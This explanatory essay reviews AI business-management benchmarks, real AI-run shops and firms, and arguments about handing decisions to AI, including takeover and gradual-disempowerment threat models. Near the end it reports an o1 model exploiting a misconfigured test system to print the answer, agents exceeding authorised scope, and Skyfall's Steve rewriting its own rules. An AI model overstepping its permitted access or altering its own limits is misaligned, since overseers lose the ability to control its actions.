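The simple rule that beat every model offers three plans, at $12, $25 and $55 a month. Each day it spends $6,000 on improving the product for one group of customers, $200 on general development and, from day 20, $750 on advertising to the same group. It stops this spending whenever cash falls to $100,000, and it adjusts computing capacity by at most one step a week. It does no market research and never negotiates. It finished with $15.8 million, $3.1 million more than the best run by any model.

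But the rule had two unfair advantages, which Chen and colleagues describe in an appendix. It looks up the best advertising channel for its chosen customers in the simulator's table and always uses that channel. The agents can't see this table and have to work out the best channel from sales records. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 put more of their advertising money into the best channel than random guessing would, while three of the weakest models put in less.

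The researchers also tried 24 versions of the rule and reported the best one. They tested all 24 on the same sequence of random events that the models faced, so the best version's settings may partly suit that sequence. Each model had only three attempts. A fairer test would require the rule to find the best channel by trial and error, in simulated worlds that weren't used to choose its settings. Without such a test, the rule's lead over Claude Fable 5 is weak evidence of better management.

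The rule is better evidence against the 13 models that finished every run with less than $1 million. It shows that a company could do well in this world by picking one group of customers and steadily improving the product for them. Agents could discover this strategy without the hidden table, but most didn't.

The result doesn't show whether people manage better than AI, because no person played. The rule is also an algorithm, and it ran the same way every day for 500 days. An LLM agent might well design such a rule itself if it could replay the 500 days 24 times, as the researchers did, but a real company can't restart after a bad year.

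Chen and colleagues also estimate that the best possible manager could finish with about $2.2 billion, far more than even $15.8 million. But nobody could carry out the plan behind that estimate, because it starts every research project on the first day, at a cost of $9.2 million, when the company has $1 million. The researchers call it an approximate calculation rather than a strategy anyone could follow, so the estimate doesn't measure how far the agents fell short.

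### Raising money too late

The lending company starts with $15 million in cash and 5,000 borrowers, and the agent has to keep it in business for 11 years. Each month, the agent can close the books, ask investors or lenders for money, or do nothing. Closing the books produces accurate accounts but uses up that month's action. The agent can also request reports and forecasts, though these are less useful if the books are out of date.

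A request for money may fail. If it succeeds, the company gets 70 to 100% of what it asked for, and the money takes one to six months to arrive. Suppose a request has a 60% chance of success and every delay is equally likely. With three months of cash left, a single request has a 30% chance of saving the company. Asking again in each of the next two months raises the chance only to about 50%. With ten months of cash left, the company could ask four months in a row and have a 97% chance of getting money in time. The finance chief therefore has to ask for money while the company still looks healthy.

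Han and colleagues describe two runs that failed in different ways. In one, GPT-5.4 looked through the company's information at the start, then relied on those figures from months 1 to 27 as they became outdated. After that, it stopped engaging with the task and let the cash run out. Across all its runs, GPT-5.4 did nothing in 99% of months, and the company lasted 43 months on average.

Qwen3.5-397B stayed active but also acted too late. It made an optimistic plan in the first month without checking the company's records, then repeatedly requested forecasts for two years, and each seemed to confirm the plan. It requested money only when the company had almost none left. It never closed the books in any of its runs, so its forecasts were never based on accurate accounts.

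Most failures came between months 40 and 60, when the simulated economy went into a downturn. The agents that survived had usually built up a reserve beforehand.

The best model was, surprisingly, Qwen3.5-9B, which is about a fortieth the size of Qwen3.5-397B. It survived four of its five runs, while the larger model survived one. If the two were equally good, luck would produce a gap at least that large about a fifth of the time, so this isn't strong evidence that small models manage money better. (The overall survival figure of 16% matches 8 of 50 runs and seems to leave out Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose results fit two runs, one of which survived. Including them makes it 9 of 52, or 17%.)

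### The human experts

Two finance professionals, one with more than 8 years of experience and the other with more than 14, played the same simulation, and both survived. The score is mostly five times the last year's revenue plus the remaining cash. The professionals averaged $152 million, compared with $79 million for Qwen3.5-9B. They closed the books in 94% of months and asked for money only four or five times each on average, but three-quarters of their requests succeeded.

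The two seem to have followed different plans. The published averages and spreads imply that one raised about $110 million, all by selling shares, while the other raised about $304 million and borrowed half of it. Both kept accurate accounts and built up cash early, which may matter more than how they raised the money.

This is one of the few direct comparisons with experienced people, but it was probably not fair. Before the test, two experts had checked the simulator's results from start to finish for realism. Han and colleagues report the same lengths of experience for those experts as for the two players, so they were probably the same people. The simulated economy follows the same path in every run, so anyone who had studied a complete run might have known that a downturn was coming, while the models had to guess.

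Inside knowledge can't explain all of the gap, though, because GPT-5.4 could have noticed that its cash was running out without foreseeing a recession. A comparison with finance professionals who had never seen the simulator would show how much of the experts' lead came from skill. It should include more than two professionals, since two are too few to estimate how often an experienced finance chief would fail.

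### A newer model that beats its rule

OutfitterBench has a fairer fixed rule and newer models. The agent runs a shop that starts with 3,000 yuan and 27 pieces of equipment and receives about 1,100 booking requests over the season. It decides which bookings to accept, what to charge, what to buy and how much equipment to withhold from walk-in customers. Its score is the value it adds to the business, counting cash and the resale value of equipment and subtracting debts. An agent therefore can't score well just by running down the business for cash, as two agents did in CEO-Bench.

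The rule stocks 12 products at fixed prices and accepts a booking if the rent is likely to exceed the cost of cleaning and the equipment is likely to be available. It uses only information that the agents can also see, but the researchers chose its products and prices by hand, so it may benefit from their understanding of the simulator.

| | Value added in world 1 (yuan) | Value added in world 2 (yuan) | Average bookings served |
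|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2,460 | 2,653 | 254 |
| Fixed rule | 1,104 | 1,135 | 157 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1,237 | 658 | 207 |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 1,198 | 274 | 263 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 610 | 662 | 297 |
| Kimi K3 | 403 | −94 | 239 |
| GLM 5.2 | 120 | −582 | 244 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −645 | −502 | 295 |

(A "world" is one fixed sequence of weather, customers and other events.)

GPT-6.1 Sol more than doubled the rule's result in both worlds, which shows that an LLM agent can run a business better than a simple rule. This doesn't contradict CEO-Bench's results for the models it tested, because the newest OpenAI model among them was GPT-5.6 Sol and the business sold software rather than renting out tents. Each model played only once in each world, so the order of the middle models could easily change with more runs.

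Four of the seven models did worse than the rule in both worlds, though all four served many more customers. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash handled nearly twice as many bookings as the rule and lost money. The extra business cost more in equipment, cleaning and compensation than it earned.

### How an agent forgets a rule it has already used

The shop's failures were more ordinary than bankruptcy. One of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's mistakes happened like this:

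1. Equipment that comes back from a customer has to go through cleaning, so the shop can't rent it out again the same day. The agent had applied this rule correctly earlier.
2. Late in the season, it saw that an upcoming booking needed three chairs and that only one would be ready. The rest were due back on the day of the booking.
3. It then noticed that the booking was already confirmed, and took this as evidence that same-day reuse must be allowed. In fact, the system confirms whatever a customer agrees to and leaves the shop to check its own stock.
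4. It wrote its new conclusion in a note for the next day.
5. The chairs came back on time, but they were still in cleaning when the customer arrived.

The note made the mistake worse. Each day in OutfitterBench begins with a new session, and the agent knows only what is in its notes and the business records. CEO-Bench clears the agent's history every week, except for a memory file that the agent edits. One wrong sentence in the notes can therefore replace a rule the agent had previously understood. Human managers forget things too, but one who had cancelled bookings because of unwashed chairs would probably remember why.

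Huang and colleagues found such conflicts were common. On a typical day, DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM and MiMo had too little equipment on the way for 21 to 34% of their pending bookings, compared with 6 to 9% for GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5. The researchers suggest pairing agents with dependable software that checks every new commitment against existing ones. A conventional solver or even a simple calendar could do this.

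Claude Opus 5.5 kept its promises fairly well but charged too little, which checking the calendar would not have fixed. The researchers found 77 cases where it and GPT-6.1 Sol rented the same equipment to the same customer for the same dates. Opus charged less in 75 of them, and 30 to 37% less overall. After customers rejected a price, it repeatedly wrote in its notes that it should offer concessions. It charged 33 yuan each for two bookings of a table, chairs and cookware, while GPT-6.1 Sol charged 60. Opus later had to turn down other customers because the cookware was out on these cheap rentals.

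GPT-6 Luna was slow to act on its own analysis. It considered buying a comfortable chair for about 36 yuan, when it already owned one that had cost about 103. It worked out how long the cheaper chair would take to pay for itself and which item it could sell to fund the purchase. When it reviewed its stock two weeks later, it didn't return to the idea, and it took more than two months to buy the chairs. During that time, walk-in customers asked for 141 comfortable chairs. Luna supplied 16 and GPT-6.1 Sol supplied 46, though price differences also affected those numbers.

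Even GPT-6.1 Sol made a basic scheduling error when it rented its only long-lasting lantern to two customers for overlapping dates, although both bookings were visible when it accepted the second. So an agent can perform far better than a rule on average and still make a mistake that the rule would have prevented.

### Doing less as the job grows

The football study tests whether agents that can do the parts of a job can do the whole job. It gives each model three roles of increasing responsibility. A coach picks the team and tactics, a recruiter can also buy players, and a manager can also sell players and must look after the budgets.

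GPT-5.6 earned an average of 46 league points as coach and 58 as recruiter, but only 47 as manager. The club's performance fell mainly because the agent tried to do less. It skipped 57.9% of its decisions as manager, compared with 1.1% as recruiter. It made no invalid moves, and clubs accepted its bids for players about as often as before.

The other three models coped with the larger job. As managers, they beat a simple rule's average result by 0.6 to 0.8 standard deviations, a clear but not overwhelming lead. So passivity is not a fixed weakness of all LLM agents, and a model's results in one role don't reliably show how it will do with more responsibility.

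Zang compares agents with a rule rather than with people. He notes that FM-Bench, a similar benchmark in which agents manage football clubs for up to 20 seasons, includes human players. Comparisons with human players are useful because football managers face rivals, limited budgets and results that take years to arrive, and because many people already know how to play management games. An experienced player would be a tougher opponent than a volunteer who has just read the instructions.

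The software around a model can also affect how active it is. Chen and colleagues normally ran every model in the same simple program. When they moved Claude Fable 5 to Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol to OpenAI's Codex, two software engineering programs, the agents took fewer steps each day and made less money. In the football study, the same kind of change mostly helped. Two DeepSeek models scored higher as managers with Claude Code, Codex or another coding program than with Zang's basic one, which gives the model no memory between steps. A poor result in one of these tests may therefore be due as much to the surrounding program as to the model.

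### Moving money between business units

Besides keeping a business running, a chief executive sometimes has to move money out of a division that the company's managers like and put it somewhere else. The reallocation benchmark, confusingly also called CEO-Bench, tests this decision. It gives a model a company's current state, the company's past decisions and conflicting advice from the heads of finance, technology, operations and marketing. The model decides how much of the budget to move, and where.

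In one scenario, the company had 8.2 months of cash left and heavy debts, but one of its units was in a fast-growing market. The marketing chief wanted to move 20 to 25% of the budget. The finance chief warned that a large shift could cause trouble with lenders, and the technology chief thought the growing unit couldn't yet absorb more than 6 percentage points. GPT-OSS-20B moved 12% and scored 85. Claude 3.5 Haiku moved 21%, as the marketing chief had asked, and scored 54. Nemotron-Nano-9B moved 6% and scored 61.

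Claude 3.5 Haiku had been too bold with a fragile company, but in another scenario it stuck too closely to an old plan. The company had spent several rounds building up a unit whose market then shrank by 35%. Claude moved only 3% of the budget, on the grounds that the unit still had long-term potential, and scored 35. Qwen-Plus moved 22% and scored 88.

The most common fault was moving too little money. Dai and colleagues scored each plan against ranges they considered acceptable, rather than testing which plan would earn the most, so "too little" means less than they thought wise. They favour boldness partly because of a McKinsey study of 1,600 companies, in which those that moved more than half of their capital spending between units over a decade created more value. That doesn't prove that moving money caused the success, because a company with a booming new division has a more obvious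 place to put its money than one whose divisions are all struggling.

The models are also small or old by the standards of late 2026, and each attempted each scenario only once. No people took the test, although the researchers propose trying it on business students and executives. The benchmark can show how an agent might go wrong, but not whether an executive would choose better.

In Allen and McDonald's simulations, which come from strategy teaching, models outperformed people. Dai and colleagues cite that work and another study as finding that models write coherent strategies but struggle to adapt, respond to competitors and differentiate a company from its rivals. Both findings can be true, because the people playing may have struggled with those things too. Teaching simulations are mostly for students, so outperforming the people who play them does not show that a model could outperform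 an experienced executive.

### Shops with real customers

The simulated customers in CEO-Bench and OutfitterBench follow fixed formulas, so unlike real customers, they can't flatter the manager, invent a discount or claim that somebody promised them a refund. Chen and colleagues chose formulas partly because of a problem with Vending-Bench, an earlier simulation by the company Andon Labs in which an agent runs a vending machine. A language model plays the supplier in Vending-Bench, and the agent can get better terms by making promises that no real supplier would believe.

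In the second version of Vending-Bench, Claude Fable 5 turned $500 into an average of about $5,700 over a simulated year, across five runs. Its balance grew fairly steadily once it had found good products and suppliers. The vending business is much easier to run than the software company because the agent can see within days whether a product sells.

Real customers were harder to deal with. In a 2025 trial called Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent chose the stock, set prices and answered messages, while people did the physical work. The shop lost money. According to Anthropic, the agent ignored an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and gave a discount to Anthropic staff, who made up nearly all of its customers.

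A second phase, with newer models and better tools, went much better, and few weeks ended in a loss. Anthropic attributed much of the improvement to procedures that made the agent check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. These worked a little like the fixed rules in the simulations, because they kept the agent from deciding the same question differently each time a customer asked. Staff could still talk the agent into bad deals.

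Andon Labs has since put agents in charge of shops and a café in Stockholm. These are the closest tests to ordinary business, since the suppliers, customers and bills are all real. They can show what an agent does when a delivery is late or a worker is ill, events that a simulation's designers may not have thought to include. But neither Project Vend nor these trials had a person running an identical business at the same time. That makes a profit or loss hard to interpret, since many new cafés lose money under human managers too.

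A fair test would randomly assign an agent or a person to run each of many similar shops. If the agents' true average profits were higher by half the typical spread in profits between shops, researchers would need about 64 shops in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large retail chain could run that experiment for a year, but a government could not test an AI on national strategy this way because it would not have 128 similar countries to compare.

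## Whether a better plan is a reason to hand over the decision

Suppose the relief agency runs a fair test and finds that an AI plans its regions better than its managers do. According to the plane-and-rocket argument, AI will thereby take over the decisions. "Thereby" could express a prediction that better plans will cause organisations to give AI authority, or a justification, that better plans are a good enough reason to do so.

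An agency can use an AI's plan without giving up the decision, so having a better plan is not in itself a reason to delegate. If the agency's board receives the plan on Monday and approves it on Tuesday, the agency helps as many people as it would by letting the AI act alone, apart from any effect of the one-day delay. Delegation helps only when that delay matters or when the board would have wrongly rejected the plan.

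Anyone who justifies handing over the decision also has to address whether doing so is legitimate. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported in November that AI executives disagreed over whether people should eventually step aside. According to CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines*, Mills reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity may need to hand certain decisions to superintelligent systems.

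Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls it absurd to suggest that he wants people to hand strategic decisions to AI. In the reply quoted in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he says that supporters of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it makes better or faster decisions. He doubts this claim, but argues that even if it is true, people shouldn't give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency, and that the same applies to government by AI.

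The argument from legitimacy is strong for governments, because citizens can't easily leave a country whose decisions they had no part in. It is weaker for companies, whose customers can go elsewhere. Protecting legitimacy can also leave people without help, as when a board keeps its independence by rejecting a plan that would have helped 500 more people.

Amodei accepts that AI will do more tasks by itself, such as driving cars and designing drugs. Castro (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that the industry finds it increasingly hard to separate machines doing more of the work from machines governing people. The UK's liver score is an example, since its calculation also determines who is offered a liver first.

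Some people expect a handover without arguing that AI would make better plans. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes someone at a large AI company who expects a hopefully benevolent AI to rule humanity. This person doesn't prefer that outcome but sees no alternative once superintelligence exists, and fears extinction more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, argues that most AI companies know a handover is a bad solution but have no better one. The only better alternative he knows of is not to build superintelligent AI. A system that people couldn't control could take over even if its plans were worse than theirs.

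### What authority adds to good advice

The economist Joshua Gans's working paper *AI as Strategist* (2025), which shares its title with Mazarr's chapter, examines when an AI strategist would need authority. In his model, an organisation faces several linked decisions, each of which can earn money by suiting the outside world or by fitting the other decisions. For example, large trucks are no use to the relief agency if its warehouse gates admit only small ones.

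A strategist, human or AI, studies one decision and announces what to do. A strategist with *control* can simply impose that choice. One with only *influence* has to rely on the manager responsible, who follows the advice with probability ρ and otherwise does what he or she thinks best. Suppose the strategist is right with probability *s* and the manager with probability *m*. Leaving aside how the decisions fit together, the chance of a right choice is *s* under control and ρ*s* + (1 − ρ)*m* under influence. Control therefore adds

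(1 − ρ)(*s* − *m*)

If managers always follow an AI's advice, giving it control over the decision adds nothing. Gans presumes that AI is better at decisions with plenty of data and that people are better at decisions that depend on judgment. He also expects managers to follow an AI more readily when it can support its advice with data. So an AI may need less formal authority where its analysis is strongest.

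His example compares reorganising a supply chain, where data is plentiful, with entering a new market:

| | Supply chain: AI | Supply chain: person | New market: AI | New market: person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist is right | 90% | 75% | 70% | 80% |
| Managers are right by themselves | 80% | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| Managers follow the advice | 85% | 70% | 40% | 80% |
| Right choice with advice only | 88.5% | 76.5% | 64% | 76% |
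| Right choice with control | 90% | 75% | 70% | 80% |

(The last two rows apply the formulas above to the figures in the example.)

Giving the AI control over market entry improves its results by 6 percentage points, compared with only 1.5 for control over the supply chain. But a human strategist who can only give advice gets market entry right 76% of the time, compared with 70% for an AI with full control. So control helps the AI most in market entry, where the organisation should prefer a person.

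Control can also help by making decisions fit together. A strategist with mediocre judgment about trucks could still save money by making everyone buy trucks that fit the gates. Gans's full formula includes this benefit, but it also assumes that advice is only as reliable as the managers' own judgment, even when they follow it. The formula therefore gives control some value even when everyone follows the advice, which seems wrong because the organisation makes the same choice either way.

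Gans argues that control is typically most valuable to an AI when there is a moderate amount of data. With very little data, the AI has nothing useful to offer, and with a lot, managers follow its advice anyway. In between, it may have found something useful but can't convince them. Gans suggests giving AI formal control over decisions in this middle range, under human oversight, and reducing that control as people come to trust its record.

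This reverses the usual order, in which people earn trust before they get authority. It works in the model because *s* is higher than *m* by assumption. A real organisation doesn't know either number at the start, and managers who ignore the AI may have good reasons. Where data is plentiful, Gans would leave formal control with people, so that somebody is accountable, and have the AI influence their decisions.

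The results of Gans's model depend heavily on the split between data and judgment. Gans admits that this split in a sense "lacks foundation" and comes from stereotypes about people and machines. The Kickstarter contest fits the split poorly, because ranking unfamiliar products seems to need judgment and the best language model did well at it. If AI is better at both kinds of decision, Gans's model gives no general reason to keep people in charge of market entry.

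### How control could shift without a handover

A person can keep formal authority after losing real control. The Business Times article *Will companies ever be run by an AI CEO?* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said he could see himself remaining the public face of a largely automated company. The article, by two management professors, compares this to the Mechanical Turk, an 18th-century chess machine with a human player hidden inside, except that here the person would hide the machine.

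A manager can hand over decisions to an AI out of habit, without any formal change in who makes them. If an AI's recommendations are right 98% of the time, a manager who checks the first 50 has a 36% chance of finding no errors. The manager may then reasonably conclude that checking is a waste of time and start approving everything.

Speed has a similar effect. If a board takes a day to examine a plan and the AI revises it every hour, the plan will be 24 versions out of date by the time the board finishes. The board can either slow the AI down or approve general rules and let the AI choose the plans.

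People can also lose the skill to check an AI's work. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had started using AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28% of patients before it was introduced and in 22% afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. The result is still worrying because the doctors were experienced and the change took only months. A board that hasn't written a strategy for ten years might lose far more skill.

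Competition can push organisations to give up checks that they would all prefer to keep. Suppose two shipping firms use AI to set routes and prices, and each earns $10 million a year when both have staff check the plans. If one firm drops the checks, it reacts faster and earns $12 million, while the other earns $6 million. If both drop them, each earns $8 million. Each firm earns more without checks whatever its rival does, so both drop them, and each earns $2 million a year less than if both had kept them.

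*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence over society without any AI seizing power. Companies serve people partly because they need workers and customers, and governments do so partly because they need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work and generates most of the tax revenue, governments will have less reason to listen to citizens, even if elections continue. Companies that depend on AI could then use their wealth to change laws and public opinion, making it harder for citizens to reverse the process.

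Critics reply that people could have capable AIs working for them too. An AI adviser could warn a voter that a new law would weaken elections, and shareholders could use one to supervise a company. Because the process would be gradual, people would also have time to respond. This is a good reply if the problem is that people don't notice what is happening. It is less convincing for the shipping firms, because each firm's adviser could correctly tell it to drop the checks. The firms need an enforceable agreement, which their advisers might help them negotiate but couldn't impose.

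Handing decisions to AI could cause harm even if the AI has no aims of its own. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument about AI catastrophe concerns systems that combine advanced abilities with planning and an understanding of power, but a person could supply the last two. The Stuxnet computer worm had no aims, yet it damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges because people had chosen the target and planned the attack. A ruler who depends on 10,000 officials has to keep most of them willing to obey, but if AI does their work, the ruler needs only the few people who control it.

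Human plots may be easier to stop than an AI acting alone, because the people involved have to communicate and spend money, which leaves evidence for investigators. One person can also direct only so many systems at once. But giving a decision to AI can amount to giving it to whoever sets the AI's objective.

### The case that people will keep control

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the opposite view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change factories because owners had to reorganise the work around it. They expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because laws, habits and organisations take time to change. They also expect more human jobs to consist of deciding what AI should do and supervising it as machines take over more tasks.

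They also distinguish an AI's ability to plan from its power to act. An AI that writes an excellent strategy can't spend money unless somebody gives it access to a bank account. Organisations can limit that access, audit what the AI does and install automatic cut-offs, much as they already do with other dangerous machines. In their view, supervision doesn't require a person to approve every action.

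Narayanan and Kapoor think competition often favours control, because customers and regulators punish companies whose products fail. For example, self-driving car companies with poor safety records fell behind. In the shipping example, if accidents and fines cost a firm without checks an average of $5 million a year, both firms keep their checks. When its rival keeps them, a firm earns $10 million by keeping its own and $7 million by dropping them. When its rival drops them, it earns $6 million by keeping its own and $3 million by dropping them. The outcome depends on whether the firm that takes the risk also pays for the damage, which is more likely when a car crashes than when voters slowly lose influence.

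Controls can also fail. *OpenAI o1 System Card* (2024) describes a security test in which the program that the o1 model was supposed to break into failed to start. The model found a misconfigured part of the test system and used it to start a modified copy of the program that printed the answer. In 2026, AI agents in other tests also exceeded their authorised scope. These incidents are consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's call for stronger controls, but they count against assuming that existing controls will work. Narayanan and Kapoor's view of people as supervisors also depends on those people keeping the skills to supervise.

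### What organisations have handed over so far

Several organisations say they have put an AI in charge. In 2022, the Chinese video game company NetDragon named a program called Tang Yu chief executive of its main subsidiary. The drinks company Dictador also made Mika, a humanoid robot, its chief executive. Professors in The Business Times say both appointments were probably publicity stunts. Clubic's *Ces anciens de Microsoft vont racheter une société* reports that the two systems were never truly autonomous and only supported human decisions.

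People kept legal authority at both NetDragon and Dictador. At Dictador, human executives also continued to make the major decisions, according to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO*. So we can't judge from either company's results how well an AI runs a business. NetDragon's share price rose for a while after Tang Yu's appointment, but a share price also responds to new games, the wider market and publicity about the appointment.

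In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that Diella, an AI system that had helped citizens use the government's website, would become the minister responsible for public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services. The president's decree made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, so a person still held the legal authority.

Rama promised tenders free of corruption. Even if corruption falls, nobody can credit Diella with the drop without knowing which bids it judged, whether officials could overrule it and what they would have chosen themselves. An official who could change the system's instructions might no longer need to bribe a committee to favour a company.

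Skyfall AI, a start-up based in San Francisco and Toronto, planned a more serious test. As of July, it intended to buy a small online business for up to $1 million, let an AI run it and double its revenue in six months. PYMNTS reported that people would keep only legal and regulatory duties, such as signing the purchase documents, setting up bank accounts and filing taxes.

By November, Skyfall had bought three businesses, and its system, Steve, was running them. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* that a human owner sets the direction and approves the most important decisions. That leaves people with more control than the July plan suggested. Skyfall co-founder Kaheer Suleman has also said that responsibility must stay with humans, according to Clubic.

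The first results are mixed. One business had increased its monthly revenue by 127.7%, another's was 3% below its level at purchase, and the third was too new to judge. Skyfall AI says the second business had been shrinking for five years and has now stabilised.

Revenue growth of 127.7% is impressive, but it is hard to say how much of it Steve caused. Skyfall measured growth over the last quarter, while Steve had been running the business for "over two months", so some of the growth may have come before Steve took over. Revenue also leaves out costs, and a company can raise sales by spending heavily on advertising. Most importantly, as with Project Vend, no human manager ran a similar business for comparison.

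The businesses are also unusually easy to manage in that they have few staff. BetaKit's *They helped pioneer deep learning in Canada* (2026) says Skyfall was looking for companies run by their owners or with one to five workers, who would receive a departure package. A critic writing for UNLEASH (2026), a human resources publication, objects that such a firm is too small an organisation to test an AI chief executive. It has no middle managers who might misunderstand a decision or teams that might ignore it. Even so, two of Steve's agents kept passing a website update back and forth, because neither took on the task and one lacked the access to make the change. Steve then changed its own rules so that a coordinating agent would settle such disputes.

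### Deciding how much to delegate

An organisation can delegate some decisions without delegating all of them. For each kind of decision, it could follow four steps:

1. Compare the AI with the best available alternative, which will often be experienced people using AI tools.
2. Run the AI alongside people before giving it authority, with both sides recording their choices before the results arrive.
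3. Work out how hard a mistake would be to reverse and how bad the worst plausible loss would be.
4. Name a person who will answer for the results and who has the time, information and power to stop the system.

In the first step, the organisation has to test people and AI working together, because adding a human check doesn't always help. For example, merging the best investor's ranking with Gemini's produced a worse ranking than Gemini's alone. The second step works best for frequent decisions with quick results, such as weekly stock orders. A company learns less from it about a merger, because if it rejects the AI's choice, it usually never finds out what would have happened.

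The third step is necessary because a plan with the better average result can still be the worse choice. Suppose the relief agency's AI proposes keeping all its food in one large warehouse, which is cheap to run, while the managers prefer three smaller ones in different towns. Each year there is a 1% chance of a flood that would destroy the only warehouse under the AI's plan, or one of the three under the managers' plan. If the agency loses all its food, its donors leave and it closes permanently.

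| | People helped in an ordinary year | People helped in a flood year | Average in the first year | Expected total over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large warehouse | 10,500 | 0, and the agency closes | 10,395 | About 271,000 |
| Three small warehouses | 10,000 | 7,000 | 9,970 | About 299,000 |

The AI's plan helps 425 more people on average in the first year, and its expected total stays ahead for nine years. After that it falls behind, because the agency is increasingly likely to have closed. The chance of at least one flood over 30 years is 26%. The agency should therefore reject the large warehouse, even though it is the right choice for an AI told to maximise the number of people helped this year.

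Running the two plans alongside each other probably wouldn't reveal the problem. A three-year trial has a 97% chance of passing without a flood, and the AI's plan would then look better every year. The agency has to ask directly what would happen if it lost the warehouse.

The agency also has to ask how reliable the 1% figure is. The large warehouse is better over 30 years only if the yearly chance of a flood is below about 0.3%. Ten years without a flood wouldn't show whether the chance is 1% or 0.3%, since that would happen about 90% of the time in the first case and 97% in the second. When the records are this short and the loss is permanent, the agency should probably choose the small warehouses even if its best estimate slightly favours the large one.

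The agency can still use the AI. Its board could require at least three warehouses in different towns, then let the AI decide what to store in each and which trucks to send. The agency loses only an afternoon to a bad delivery route and can change it the next day, so asking a director to approve every route would waste time. The board would keep control of the number of warehouses, because a mistake there could end the agency.

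Skyfall's system has a practical way to set such limits. Before Steve acts, software checks the proposed action against the owner's rules and assigns it to one of four levels: act, act and notify the owner, ask for approval, or do nothing. An owner might allow automatic refunds of up to $30 and require approval for larger ones. The owner would also need a limit on the total, since 1,000 mistaken refunds of $30 would cost $30,000. Because Steve can rewrite parts of its own code, those limits should be in software that Steve can't change.

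The fourth step prevents an organisation from blaming the machine. In 2024, a British Columbia tribunal heard the case of Jake Moffatt, who had relied on Air Canada's website chatbot when it wrongly told him he could claim a bereavement discount after booking. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's information. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. International Business Times Australia's *AI Safety for Business*, by a trial lawyer who now builds AI, notes that the ruling bound only the two parties but follows the old legal principle that whoever acts through another is responsible for what the other does.

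Making someone legally responsible can still leave nobody really in control. If a director has one minute to approve each of 400 decisions a day, naming that director mostly gives the company someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. The lawyer suggests recording who approved each tool and who can switch it off. The relief agency could name its regional director for deliveries and its board for warehouses. The director could also plan a day's routes without the AI once a month, so that somebody would still know how if the agency had to switch it off.
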